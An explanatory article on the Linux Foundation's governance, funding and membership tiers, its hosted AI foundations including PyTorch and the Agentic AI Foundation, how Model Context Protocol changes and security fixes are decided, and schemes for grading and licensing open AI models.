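# The Linux Foundation and open-source AI governance

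## What the Linux Foundation is, who pays for it and who decides

The Linux Foundation is an American non-profit organisation that looks after software and technical standards on behalf of the companies and developers who share them. It is named after Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, but Linux is now a small part of its work. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), it serves nearly 1,500 project communities and has 2,126 members. Its executive director, Jim Zemlin, has led it from the start.

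Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. This definition is harder to apply to AI models. A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers set during training, and a developer can publish those while keeping the data and training code private. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer releases the rest. In AI, the foundation mostly hosts software and standards for building, running and connecting models, rather than models themselves.

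Competing companies share code that does not set them apart. A bank, a phone maker and a cloud provider all need an operating system, but none of them wins customers by having a private one, so each does better paying for part of a common one. However, a company that owns a project's name, runs its accounts and writes its rules can favour its own products once rivals depend on the code, or put later versions under a stricter licence. The rivals could copy the code and develop it separately (a fork), but they would lose the name and probably many of the users. Most of that danger goes away if a third party controls the trademark, the bank account and the rules. The Linux Foundation calls this neutral governance, meaning that no single company controls a project's name, assets and rules.

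The foundation formed in 2007, when the Open Source Development Labs, which technology companies had set up in 2000 to support Linux, merged with the Free Standards Group, which Zemlin ran. In 2015 Google gave it Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, and that project became the model for later ones. The foundation turned to AI in March 2018 with the LF Deep Learning Foundation, now LF AI & Data. Meta gave it PyTorch, widely used software for building neural networks, in September 2022. It introduced a scheme for grading the openness of models in 2024 and a licence for releasing them in 2025. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation, for software agents that act on a user's behalf, with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. Zemlin compared the moment to the arrival of Kubernetes.

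### A trade association with seats by tier

The foundation is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, the class for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and donors cannot deduct their gifts from tax. Many other open-source bodies are 501(c)(3) charities. Karen Sandler (2016), in *I’m Running for the Linux Foundation Board of Directors*, explained that a charity works for the general public, while a trade association works for the common business interest of its members. Sandler ran a charity, the Software Freedom Conservancy, and was not a neutral observer, but her description fits the bylaws of the Linux Foundation (2024), which make it a "mutual benefit corporation" under Oregon law. A trade association has no obligation to do public good, but Zemlin argued, in a reply Sandler reported with some sympathy, that nothing stops it from doing so where that suits its members.

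Members pay dues according to their tier, which also determines their say on the board. *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a 2026 Linux Foundation membership agreement, lists the dues below. The board seats come from the bylaws.

| Tier | Yearly dues | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $500,000 | One for each member, up to 20 |
| Gold | $100,000 | Three for the whole tier |
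| Silver | $5,000 to $20,000, by number of employees | One for the whole tier |
| Associate (non-profits and governments) | None | None, and no vote |

The dues have not changed in a decade. Information Age's *Linux Foundation causes uproar by quietly removing community representation from its board* listed the same three price levels in 2016.

The board itself can appoint up to five more people as at-large directors. One of those seats goes to a representative of the Technical Advisory Board, a group of developers who work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A full board would have 29 directors, 24 of them chosen by paying members. The bylaws also require there to be fewer at-large directors than directors chosen by members. No corporate group may have more than two people on the board, which prevents one company from taking it over but doesn't prevent companies from controlling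 it collectively.

Ordinary members vote on very little beyond these elections. The board controls the foundation's business and appoints the executive director, whom it can dismiss at any time, with or without cause. Zemlin therefore works for a board that the largest members dominate, but he is influential himself. He decides who is admitted as a member unless the board rules otherwise, and he presents the foundation's public case on AI.

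The board page of the foundation's 2025 annual report lists 23 people, 18 of them with a company affiliation. The companies include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, although Anthropic created one of the foundation's most prominent AI projects, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

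The foundation forecast revenue of $311.3 million for 2025. It expected $133.3 million (43%) to come from membership dues and donations, $83.6 million (27%) from project services, $58.6 million (19%) from event tickets and sponsorship, and $29.6 million (just under 10%) from training and certification.

Tax returns show a lower figure for the year before. The latest one in ProPublica's *The Linux Foundation*, part of a public database of non-profit filings, lists 2024 revenue of $220.7 million and spending of $204.4 million. The gap between the two revenue figures is not a reliable measure of one year's growth, because one is a forecast of gross revenue, the other comes from a filed return, and the foundation does not reconcile them in either document. It is safer to compare the returns with each other. They show revenue of $23.1 million in 2013 and $96.6 million in 2018, so revenue grew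 more than ninefold in the eleven years to 2024.

The foundation expected to spend $284.8 million in 2025. Of this, $181.9 million (64%) was for "project support", a single line covering hundreds of projects. The Linux kernel had its own line, at $8.4 million (3%), but AI did not. The annual report puts 12% of the foundation's projects in a category for AI, machine learning, data and analytics, but a project can cost almost nothing or many millions of dollars, so an outsider cannot work out from these accounts how much the foundation spends on AI.

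### How a hosted foundation separates money from code

Large projects usually get a hosted foundation, a body inside the Linux Foundation with its own members, budget and board. Its legal basis is a charter. One recent example, amended in May 2026, is the charter of the x402 Foundation, which supports a standard for payments over the web.

A fund raises and spends money under a governing board. The technical project is a separate body, with its own charter for the people who write the code or specification. Many projects call their leading group of developers a technical steering committee. Under the x402 charter, the governing board approves the budget, elects officers and can set up programmes to certify products as compatible, but it has "no rights, responsibilities or decision-making power" over the technical project's direction.

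Under the charter, companies pay for representation on the governing board. A premier member pays $200,000 a year, on top of Linux Foundation dues, and appoints one director. General members pay $25,000 to $75,000 and share one director, whom the governing board picks from their nominees. Since premier members appoint all the other directors, they effectively choose this one too. To nominate anyone, a general member must have made at least three technical contributions in the previous six months.

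The Linux Foundation holds the fund's money, has final authority over its use, and must approve any amendment to the charter. It or an affiliated company must own the trademarks. It also charges an administration fee of 9% of the first $1 million that the fund receives each year and 6% of the rest. A fund with ten premier members and no other income would take in $2 million and pay a fee of $150,000.

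Membership fees vary between hosted foundations. The top tier of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is limited to eight companies and costs $350,000 for an existing Linux Foundation member or $370,000 for a newcomer, according to its fee table. The $20,000 difference equals the Linux Foundation's silver dues for a very large company. A company can therefore join the top tier of the body that funds agent standards for less than the $500,000 that a platinum seat on the Linux Foundation's main board costs.

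Funding may not be separate from control of the code in every project. The Yocto Project, which makes tools for building custom versions of Linux, has a table of membership benefits on its website that offers platinum members two nominations and two votes for the technical steering committee. This would give paying members a direct say over the code, but the table is headed as a style example, so it may be a draft rather than a rule in force.

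### From a company's donation to its first outside maintainer

Harrow, an imaginary company, has written Tern, a program that shrinks AI models so they can run on cheaper chips. Tern is already open source and rivals use it, but they will not assign their own engineers to work on it because Harrow owns the name and decides what code goes into it.

Harrow approaches the Linux Foundation, and the two agree on a funding charter and a technical charter, both modelled here on x402's. Harrow then signs over the Tern trademark, and normally also the web domain and the accounts where the code is stored. It usually keeps the copyright in the code it has written, which stays available under the open-source licence. After that, Harrow cannot stop a competitor from using the name on the same terms as everyone else.

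Suppose six companies, including Harrow, then join as premier members at $200,000 each, and ten mid-sized companies join as general members at $50,000 each. The fund takes in $1.7 million, of which the Linux Foundation keeps $132,000. The governing board has seven directors, so Harrow has one vote in seven on whether to spend the rest on test servers, a security audit or a conference.

The code has not changed yet. On the first day, the technical steering committee consists of Harrow's engineers, because nobody else knows Tern well enough. Then an engineer at a rival chip company sends a correction, and a Harrow engineer reviews and accepts it. The outsider sends dozens more over some months, including a few difficult ones. Eventually the maintainers, who have the right to approve changes, vote to make the outsider the first maintainer from outside Harrow.

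Harrow gave up control of the project's name and money in an afternoon. It will lose control of the code only as outsiders earn places on the committee, which could take years, or never happen if rivals don't assign people to the work. The governing board cannot order the committee to admit anyone or stop Harrow from hiring more maintainers. Such hiring is probably the main way money still influences the code. The x402 charter nearly makes this link explicit, since an organization can qualify as a premier member by assigning the equivalent of two full-time technical staff to the standard.

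### The charge of corporate dominance

Critics have long argued that the foundation serves its corporate members at the expense of the wider community of developers. In *An Open-Source Nonprofit's Growth and Executive Pay Raise Eyebrows*, Martineau reported complaints that the foundation was losing touch with the open-source movement's egalitarian roots. (In 2024, Zemlin received about $1.4 million in compensation, and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, about $1.6 million.) Critics most often cite a change to the bylaws in January 2016.

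Until then individuals could join for $99 a year, and together they could appoint two at-large directors. The Register's *Linux Foundation quietly scraps individual memberships* (2016) compared the old bylaws with the new ones, dated 15 January, and found that the foundation had deleted the clauses granting that right. Sandler had announced in September 2015 that she would stand for one of the seats, and she published her candidacy post on 18 January, three days after individual members lost the right to elect directors.

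The timing drew suspicion because Sandler's Conservancy was backing a lawsuit in Germany against VMware, a Linux Foundation member, over its compliance with Linux's licence. The developer Matthew Garrett speculated that the lawsuit had prompted the change, but offered no direct evidence of motive (LWN, *Garrett*, 2016). Sandler would not make the accusation herself. She told Network World that the funders had always controlled the board and that the change was perhaps not a big one technically, but she worried that the board might no longer hear what community directors could tell it (*Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats*).

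Zemlin replied in a Linux Foundation statement that the structure of the board had not changed. It had kept the same directors, including the two individual directors, Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee, and the same ratio of corporate to community seats. Grant Likely, the kernel developers' director, had voted for the change. Posting as glikely (2016) in *The Linux Foundation changes its bylaws*, he wrote that the board had discussed it for years and that the individual class was "not functioning well as representation of individual developers".

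Zemlin correctly described who sat on the board that week, but the complaint was about who would choose their successors. Later in 2016 the Linux Foundation announced that Erica Brescia and Nithya Ruff, who then ran Western Digital's open-source office, would replace Augustin and Garbee. Individuals had no vote on the appointments, and the 2024 bylaws give them none. The board formally fills even the kernel developers' seat, "with the advice of" the developers' Technical Advisory Board. The bylaws therefore give corporations control of the main board. The board's reason for removing the two elected seats remains unproven, and two votes among about twenty would seldom have changed a decision.

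Ruff, who now chairs the board, offers a broader defence in the 2025 annual report, arguing that individual developers matter but companies do most of the work. Garrett had conceded part of this in 2016, noting that paid employees write much of the code in Linux. But he objected that volunteers, who also write significant parts of Linux and of the software it depends on, had lost their representation.

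Another standing complaint is that the foundation spends too little on Linux itself. Lunduke, in *Linux Foundation Drops Linux Spending to Historic Lows in 2024*, calculated that the kernel's share of revenue fell from about 3.4% in 2021 to 2.3% in 2024, and that the dollar amount was falling too. On the same measure, the forecast for 2025 is a partial recovery to 2.7%. The small share is weak evidence of neglect. Money that a company pays into a hosted foundation is for that foundation's project, so each new hosted foundation lowers the kernel's percentage without reducing its funding. The $8.4 million also excludes the salaries of kernel developers who work for other companies, which account for most of the industry's spending on Linux. The drop in dollars that Lunduke reported is harder to dismiss, because growth elsewhere would not cause it.

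## How AI projects are hosted, from PyTorch to the Model Context Protocol

The Linux Foundation keeps its main AI projects in three foundations it hosts. LF AI & Data has a broad collection of tools, the PyTorch Foundation has software for building and running models, and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) has standards and tools for software agents. Companies have handed over their projects' names and assets, as Harrow did with Tern, but much less of their control over the code.

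### LF AI & Data

LF AI & Data began in 2018 with Acumos, a platform from AT&T and the IT company Tech Mahindra that let companies package AI models and share them through a catalogue. Mazin Gilbert, who co-founded Acumos, now runs the Agentic AI Foundation.

Member companies dominate the governing board, which controls the budget. A technical advisory council admits projects and moves them through three stages: sandbox for experiments, incubation for projects that are still building a community, and graduation for established ones with contributors from several organisations. Each project's own maintainers decide what goes into its code.

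| Project | Purpose | Donor | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horovod | Splits the training of a model across many processors | Uber | 2018 |
| ONNX | File format for moving models between different software | Facebook and Microsoft | 2019 |
| Milvus | Database that finds similar texts or images | Zilliz | 2020 |
| AI Fairness 360 | Tests data and models for bias | IBM | 2020 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Tests and defends models against attacks | IBM | 2020 |
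| OPEA | Templates for building business applications with generative AI | Intel | 2024 |
| Docling | Turns documents such as PDFs into text that models can use | IBM | 2025 |

Horovod, ONNX and Milvus have all graduated. Of the seven, ONNX probably had the most to gain from a neutral host. A format for moving models between rival companies' software is useful only if the rivals adopt it, and they are less likely to do so if one of them owns it. Ownership matters less for a bias test, which works just as well if no one else uses it.

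### PyTorch and the evidence on neutral governance

When Meta transferred PyTorch in September 2022, the founding board had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, according to the Linux Foundation. Meta said the code and the way developers worked would stay the same, The Decoder reported at the time.

They did stay much the same. Meta runs its own products on the newest PyTorch code, and the public copy mirrors an internal one. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025), the most careful study of how a transfer to the Linux Foundation affects a project, reports that only Meta employees could merge changes into PyTorch as late as July 2024.

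PyTorch was a good case to study because it was open source both before and after the transfer, so any effect should come from the change in control rather than from new rights to use the code. Yue and Nagle collected the public record of code changes from April 2020 to September 2023, covering 4,138 contributors, and worked out their employers from email addresses and online profiles. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because Meta had privately approached some companies by then. They compared how the activity of different groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

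Their regression results imply the following chances that a contributor from each group would change the code in a given month.

| Group | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

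Yue and Nagle reported a 25.7% rise for outside companies, a 47.1% rise for chip makers and a 12.1% fall for the others. These percentages are hard to interpret because Yue and Nagle divided each change by the later level instead of the starting one. Measured from the start, the level for outside companies rose by about a third and the level for chip makers roughly doubled. The chip makers' rise is statistically significant, but the rise for outside companies as a whole is not once the transition is over.

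Meta's activity jumped during the transition, then fell back to about its old level. Relative to people with no known company, its change is not statistically significant when measured from April 2020, but it is a significant decline when measured from May 2020 or any later date. The total gain for PyTorch was therefore very small, and Yue and Nagle concluded that sharing control can give the original owner less reason to invest and other companies more.

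Their explanation for the difference between companies is "hold-up". A chip maker has to write a lot of code to make PyTorch run well on its own chips. If Meta controlled the project, it could later drop support for those chips and waste that work. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch faces less risk, since it can keep using the same commands whatever happens.

ChatGPT appeared two months after the transfer and increased demand for AI chips, which could have produced the same pattern. To check this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, a similar framework that Google still controlled. Chip makers did not increase their contributions there relative to other companies, so a general rush into AI probably doesn't explain the pattern.

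A harder problem is that several chip makers joined PyTorch's board around this time. They may have assigned more engineers because they had become members, not because they had stopped worrying about Meta. There is some evidence against this, since Apple also increased its contributions but did not take a seat. Still, the study covers a single transfer and has no unaffected group inside PyTorch for comparison. Nagle's laboratory also receives money from the Linux Foundation, though the foundation had no role in the study's design or analysis.

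The study supports the modest claim that neutral governance seems to reassure the companies that would lose most if a project's owner acted against their interests. It apparently reassured chip makers here while only Meta's staff could still approve changes to the code, which suggests that the chip makers cared more about who could set the project's long-term direction than about who approved each change.

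In 2025 the PyTorch Foundation took in three more projects. vLLM runs trained models efficiently for many users at once, DeepSpeed helps train very large models, and Ray spreads computing work across many machines. The foundation says it also gained 16 members that year.

Companies influence these projects through equipment as well as code. Every change to PyTorch must pass automatic tests on real hardware, and the PyTorch Foundation has acknowledged that it could not sustain this testing without help from members and partners. It named Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as critical contributors. A small chip maker that can't supply test machines is probably at a disadvantage, whatever the governance rules are.

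### The Agentic AI Foundation

The AAIF opened on 9 December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks with tools. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for a text file with instructions for coding agents working on a particular project. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that Block and Anthropic had decided one joint foundation would be stronger than two separate ones, and OpenAI soon joined them.

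The eight platinum members at launch were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Each pays $350,000 a year, for a total of at least $2.8 million. Each platinum member has a guaranteed seat on the governing board, and no platinum places are left. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect a shared representative. Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their size. These fees are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

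David Nalley of AWS chairs the board, and Zhong Wu of Shopify represents the gold members. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page, Anthropic's representative, Linzy McCartney, is an intellectual property lawyer, and OpenAI's representative, Nick Cooper, is an engineer who also helps run MCP. The Gates Foundation took a seat on the board in September 2026, as the Linux Foundation reported in *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation*.

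The board controls the budget and approves new projects. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reported that the board has set up a technical committee to review proposals, with one member from each platinum company. The companies that pay the most therefore have a strong say over which standards the foundation accepts. In a web-standards mailing-list thread, Cornejo's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Melvin Carvalho wrote that it "looks like a pay for access model". That is a fair description of the board, but not of the individual projects, whose technical decisions members cannot buy.

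The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) listed 49 members in its launch announcement. It had 146 by February 2026, 247 by August and 305 by 22 October. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) reports that 18 of the 58 newest members in the AAIF's detailed count were non-profits, universities or government bodies in a free tier. Membership shows interest in agent standards, but not how many members use them or contribute code.

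The foundation had ten projects by the same date. Two of them, agentgateway and Agent Router, manage the traffic between agents, models and tools. Four more arrived in October, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced:

- Agent Skills, from Anthropic, is a format for packaging instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them.
- Open Responses, from OpenAI, is a common format for sending requests to models from different companies.
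- OpenEnv, from Hugging Face, is a framework for the simulated environments in which developers train agents.
- OpenSandbox, from Alibaba, provides isolated spaces where agents can run code.

A donor can still benefit from a standard it no longer owns. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that OpenAI based Open Responses on its own interface, so programs written for OpenAI's models can move to or from other compatible services with few changes. A competitor with a different interface has to do more work to become compatible.

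The tenth project is Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. A shopping agent could read a merchant agent's card and request a price from that agent, even if different companies built the two agents with different software. MCP, by contrast, connects an AI application to tools and data.

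Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in August 2026, with the backing of more than 150 organisations, according to the AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). This move was within the Linux Foundation, since Google had given up ownership a year earlier.

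### What the Model Context Protocol does

A language model on its own can only produce output based on its training and its input. To look up a customer's invoices or change a calendar, it needs a connection to other software. Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers usually had to write a separate connector for each pair of application and tool, so ten applications and a hundred tools could need 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool has to support the shared protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

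Suppose a user asks an AI assistant which invoices are overdue, and the user's accounting service has an MCP server, a program that makes the service's functions available through the protocol.

1. The assistant's application asks the server which tools it offers, and the server returns a list with a description of each.
2. The application gives those descriptions to the model together with the user's question.
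3. The model chooses a tool for finding invoices and fills in the details, such as "unpaid" and "due before today".
4. The application sends this request to the server, which checks that the user has permission, searches its records and returns the result.
5. The model uses the result to write its answer.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. By the time of the donation, developers were downloading its software development kits more than 97 million times a month, and 10,000 servers were active, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. MCP had therefore already succeeded under Anthropic's ownership, so the donation can't explain its early spread.

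OpenAI and Anthropic together developed MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley wrote that the neutral structure had made this possible. But the extension launched only seven weeks after the donation, and OpenAI had been using MCP well before then, so the two companies may well have cooperated anyway.

### How a change gets into MCP

MCP has three levels of leadership. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as the software kit for one programming language. Core Maintainers decide what goes into the specification, the document that defines the protocol. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove Core Maintainers. The project introduced this structure in July 2025, and the donation didn't change it or the people in these roles.

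The Model Context Protocol guidelines describe how to add a new feature, such as a standard way to cancel a long-running task. Each new feature needs a formal proposal, called a Specification Enhancement Proposal.

The engineer first takes the idea to the working group for that part of the protocol, and the group has to agree to sponsor it. Core Maintainers can also sponsor proposals, but they rarely do for outsiders. A proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant after 180 days, though its author can revive it by finding one later.

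The engineer must also build a working prototype. When the sponsor thinks the proposal is ready, it joins a queue for review by the Core Maintainers, who consider the prototype, the benefit to users, community support and the project's published priorities.

A seven-day vote follows. Acceptance needs the support of more than half of all Core Maintainers, a group that includes the Lead Maintainers. There are currently eight Core Maintainers, so five must vote in favour, and an abstention has the same effect on acceptance as a vote against. If five vote against, the proposal fails, although the engineer can revise it and try again. Any other result returns it to draft.

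After a proposal is accepted, the engineer has to write the exact wording for the specification, and someone has to write a test that checks whether software follows the new rule. The prototype must pass that test before the sponsor marks the proposal final and the change becomes part of the protocol.

The AAIF's governing board can't accept or reject MCP proposals, order the maintainers to add a feature, or choose who the maintainers are. It can pay for conferences and other support, and admit a project that overlaps with MCP. The Linux Foundation has a more direct power through its affiliate LF Projects, which must approve any amendment to MCP's governance rules. Only Lead Maintainers can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must agree to it.

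Maintainers have used their independence to make large changes. The July 2026 version removed sessions, the lasting connections in which a server had to store information about each client. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, which makes it easier to run MCP for many users. The Agentic AI Foundation called it the largest change to the protocol since its launch.

### Whether one company controls the outcome

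Manik Surtani, the AAIF's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that its projects had "no single company controlling the outcome". This is true of MCP's name and money, and Anthropic cannot take the protocol back. The licence also lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately.

It is less clearly true of technical decisions. The Model Context Protocol rules give seats to individuals, not companies, and people keep their seats when they change jobs. The project adopted this rule to "prevent capture by any single organization", according to its governance proposal. However, the rules don't limit how many maintainers one company can employ, and the official list names the maintainers but not their employers.

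At least two of the eight work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP there, is one of the two Lead Maintainers, and Paul Carleton is a Core Maintainer. Cooper, also a Core Maintainer, works for OpenAI. Passing a change takes five votes, so two Anthropic employees can't pass one on their own, but Soria Parra is one of only two people who can veto a change and choose who else may vote.

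Anthropic therefore can't rely on those two votes to pass a change, but it probably has a better chance than any other company of blocking one. Soria Parra might use the veto only on technical grounds, as the rules intend, and Lead Maintainers have to explain their reasoning in public. Still, outsiders have to trust Soria Parra more than the governance rules. PyTorch had a stronger version of the same problem, since only Meta's employees could merge code.

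### Who answers for security flaws

MCP's rules make the Core and Lead Maintainers responsible for all aspects of the protocol, so they must fix flaws in the specification. Flaws in a software kit go first to that kit's maintainers. Maintainers are responsible for doing this work but don't promise to pay for damage, because MCP's open-source licence disclaims any warranty. Companies that run their own MCP servers have to secure them. Every proposal must include a statement on security, even if it has no security implications.

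According to Nalley, Carleton described one weakness in MCP at a conference in October 2025, two months before the donation. Many websites use a standard called OAuth to let a user give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The application's developer normally registers it with the website beforehand, so the website can identify it. With MCP, an application may connect to a server that has no record of it, so an attacker could present a malicious application as a familiar one and trick the user into approving access.

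The maintainers dealt with this through the ordinary proposal process. Under proposal 991, an application identifies itself with a web address that it controls, where it publishes its name and the addresses to which a server may return the user after approval. The server can check these details before it asks the user for permission, so the application doesn't have to register first. The November 2025 version of MCP recommended this method. It makes impersonation harder, but a web address doesn't show whether the application's owner is honest. Nalley listed registries of trusted software and further testing among the other measures under way in February 2026.

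## How a model's openness is graded and licensed

In 2024 the Generative AI Commons, a group within the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data, produced the Model Openness Framework (MOF), a scheme for grading how completely and openly a company releases a model. The foundation followed it in 2025 with OpenMDW, a licence that covers a model's weights, code, data and documentation together.

The grading framework and the licence both respond to companies' loose use of the term "open source". Many of the models they describe this way are only open-weight, and some carry conditions, such as a ban on using their outputs to train other models. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) described these practices. It also cited an earlier count which found that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, had no licence. Without one, users have no clear permission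 to change a model or pass it on.

### Two measures, three classes

White and colleagues separated two things that people often mean by "open". Completeness is how much of the material behind a model the producer releases, and openness is whether the licence on each item lets people use, change and share it freely. If a company publishes everything but forbids commercial use, the release is complete but not open. A release of only the weights, under a permissive licence, is open but far from complete.

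The MOF's three classes measure completeness. Openness is the entry condition, because a component counts only if it has an acceptable licence.

| Class | What the producer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The model's architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card |
| II, Open Tooling | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, testing and running the model, the evaluation code and data, and any supporting tools the producer wrote |
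| I, Open Science | Everything in Class II, plus a detailed research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared them, and weights saved at key stages of training |

A model card briefly describes what a model is for and how well it performs, and a data card summarises the training data. Code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). For weights, White and colleagues preferred the Community Data License Agreement (CDLA), an earlier Linux Foundation licence for sharing data. They argued that weights are data, and that most software licences don't clearly give people the right to change and share data. They still accept software licences for weights, since many producers already use them.

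Grading takes seven steps:

1. The producer lists everything that went into the model, with the version, location and licence of each item.
2. The producer matches these items to the MOF's 17 components, two of which are optional.
3. The producer checks each licence against the accepted ones.
4. The model goes into the highest class for which it has every required component under an accepted licence.
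5. The producer records the components and licences in a file that accompanies the model.
6. The producer declares the class.
7. The producer can then display a badge, and anyone who thinks the claim is wrong can dispute it.

A free website, the Model Openness Tool, automates much of the grading. The model's producer picks a licence for each component from a menu. The tool treats any component left blank as unreleased and works out the model's openness class. Its public catalogue shows which components of each model have a valid licence, which have an invalid one and which are missing.

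### How one model moves between classes

Suppose Harrow, the imaginary company behind Tern, also trains a translation model called Plover. It publishes the architecture under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, and the final weights under the CDLA. It adds a technical report with test results, a model card and a data card, all under a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit. Plover is now in Class III. Other companies can adapt it and sell products based on it, but they can't check how Harrow trained it.

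To reach Class II, Harrow has to publish the code it used to train, fine-tune, test and run Plover. It must also release its evaluation data, although for a standard public benchmark it only has to give the name and version. Outsiders can then rerun the tests and see whether they get the same scores.

Class I requires the training data, the code that cleaned it, the intermediate weights, the training logs and a full research paper. With these materials and enough computing power, an outsider could retrain Plover from scratch.

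Then Harrow's lawyers forbid military use in the licence for Plover's weights. Plover loses its Class I rating and can't qualify for the other two classes, because all three require the final weights to be under an open licence. If the lawyers had restricted only the training code, Harrow could have left that code out of its claim and still qualified for Class III.

White and colleagues applied this rule to BLOOM, a language model that the BigScience research project developed in the open. They called BLOOM "source-available" instead of open because its licence restricts how people may use it. They counted GPT-J, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, as open.

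The rule is useful to a company that wants to build on a model, since any correctly graded model is free of such restrictions. It is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how a model works, because a model with secret data and a permissive licence can get Class III, while a single restriction on the weights disqualifies a model from every class even if its data is published.

### How much a class is worth

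No central authority checks the grades. White and colleagues rely on producers' honesty, disputes from the community and the damage a false claim would do to a producer's reputation. That may be enough for licences, which anyone can read. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company has published all of its training data, so self-grading is probably least reliable in Class I.

Class I also accepts training data under any licence, or none. White and colleagues write in their list of limitations that the data must have an open licence, but their detailed rules and their table of licences both allow any. If Harrow trained Plover on a news archive licensed only for academic research, Plover could still reach Class I, even though a competitor could not lawfully use the archive to train a commercial version. The exception is probably unavoidable, because developers train most large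 language models partly on text they don't own and have no right to license.

A class is also not evidence that a model is safe. White and colleagues left bias, security, privacy and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) out of the scheme. They argue that openness lets outsiders look for these problems. That is a fair point about Classes I and II, but an auditor of a Class III model gets little beyond the weights and the producer's own description.

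### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source AI Definition, which the OSI published in October 2024, has no classes, so a system either meets it or doesn't. The producer has to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, on terms that allow any use. The producer does not have to release the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the producer selected and processed it, and where others can get any part that is publicly available or for sale.

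The OSI asks for more data disclosure than Class II, which requires only a data card, but less than Class I, which requires the datasets.

The OSI's main argument is that developers cannot lawfully share some data. A hospital may be able to train a model on patient records, for example, but it can't publish them. If the definition required the data, no such model could qualify. Critics reply that a description of the data is a poor substitute. An auditor can't search it for private information, or for test questions that leaked into the training set, and two teams that follow the same description will end up with different models.

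The MOF puts these releases in different classes instead of classifying each one as open or not. This gives users more information, but it also lets a company display an "Open Model" badge on a release that the OSI would not call open source.

Few companies meet even the OSI's softer requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the "data recipe" the OSI asks for. It is not entirely clear which test Mozilla applied, because the ten points listed beside the comparison come from the OSI's older definition for software, which does not cover training data. A full release is possible, since Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

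The definition could still change. In November 2026, the Open Source Initiative announced that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

### OpenMDW, one licence for the whole package

A producer who follows the MOF's preferences needs separate licences for code, weights and documents. Academic researchers told the Linux Foundation that they found this complicated and wanted a single licence for everything, according to Mike Dolan, the foundation's legal chief. He reported this in *For Approval* (2026), a request for the OSI to approve the OpenMDW licence. The current version, OpenMDW-1.1, has six main provisions.

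| Provision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Scope | The licence covers the "Model Materials": one or more models, plus any related data, documents and software that the provider supplies under it. |
| Grant | Users may do anything with the materials, under all the copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights in them. |
| Notices | Anyone who passes the materials on must include the licence and any relevant notices of copyright and origin. |
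| Lawsuits | A user who sues anyone, claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright, loses all rights under the licence. There is an exception for a user who is responding to a corresponding lawsuit. |
| Outputs | Users can do what they like with anything the model generates, as far as the licence is concerned. |
| Disclaimers | The provider gives no warranty, and users bear the risk that someone else has rights in the materials. |

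The disclaimers matter because a provider can license only the rights it has. If Harrow had trained Plover on novels without permission, and a court ruled that Plover infringed the novelists' copyright, OpenMDW would not protect Plover's users.

The existing licences closest to OpenMDW are MIT and Apache 2.0. MIT is about as short and permissive, but it does not expressly cover patents, data or outputs. Apache 2.0 covers patents, and a user who brings a patent suit over the software loses the patent licence. Under OpenMDW, a user who brings a patent or copyright suit over the licensed material loses all rights under the licence.

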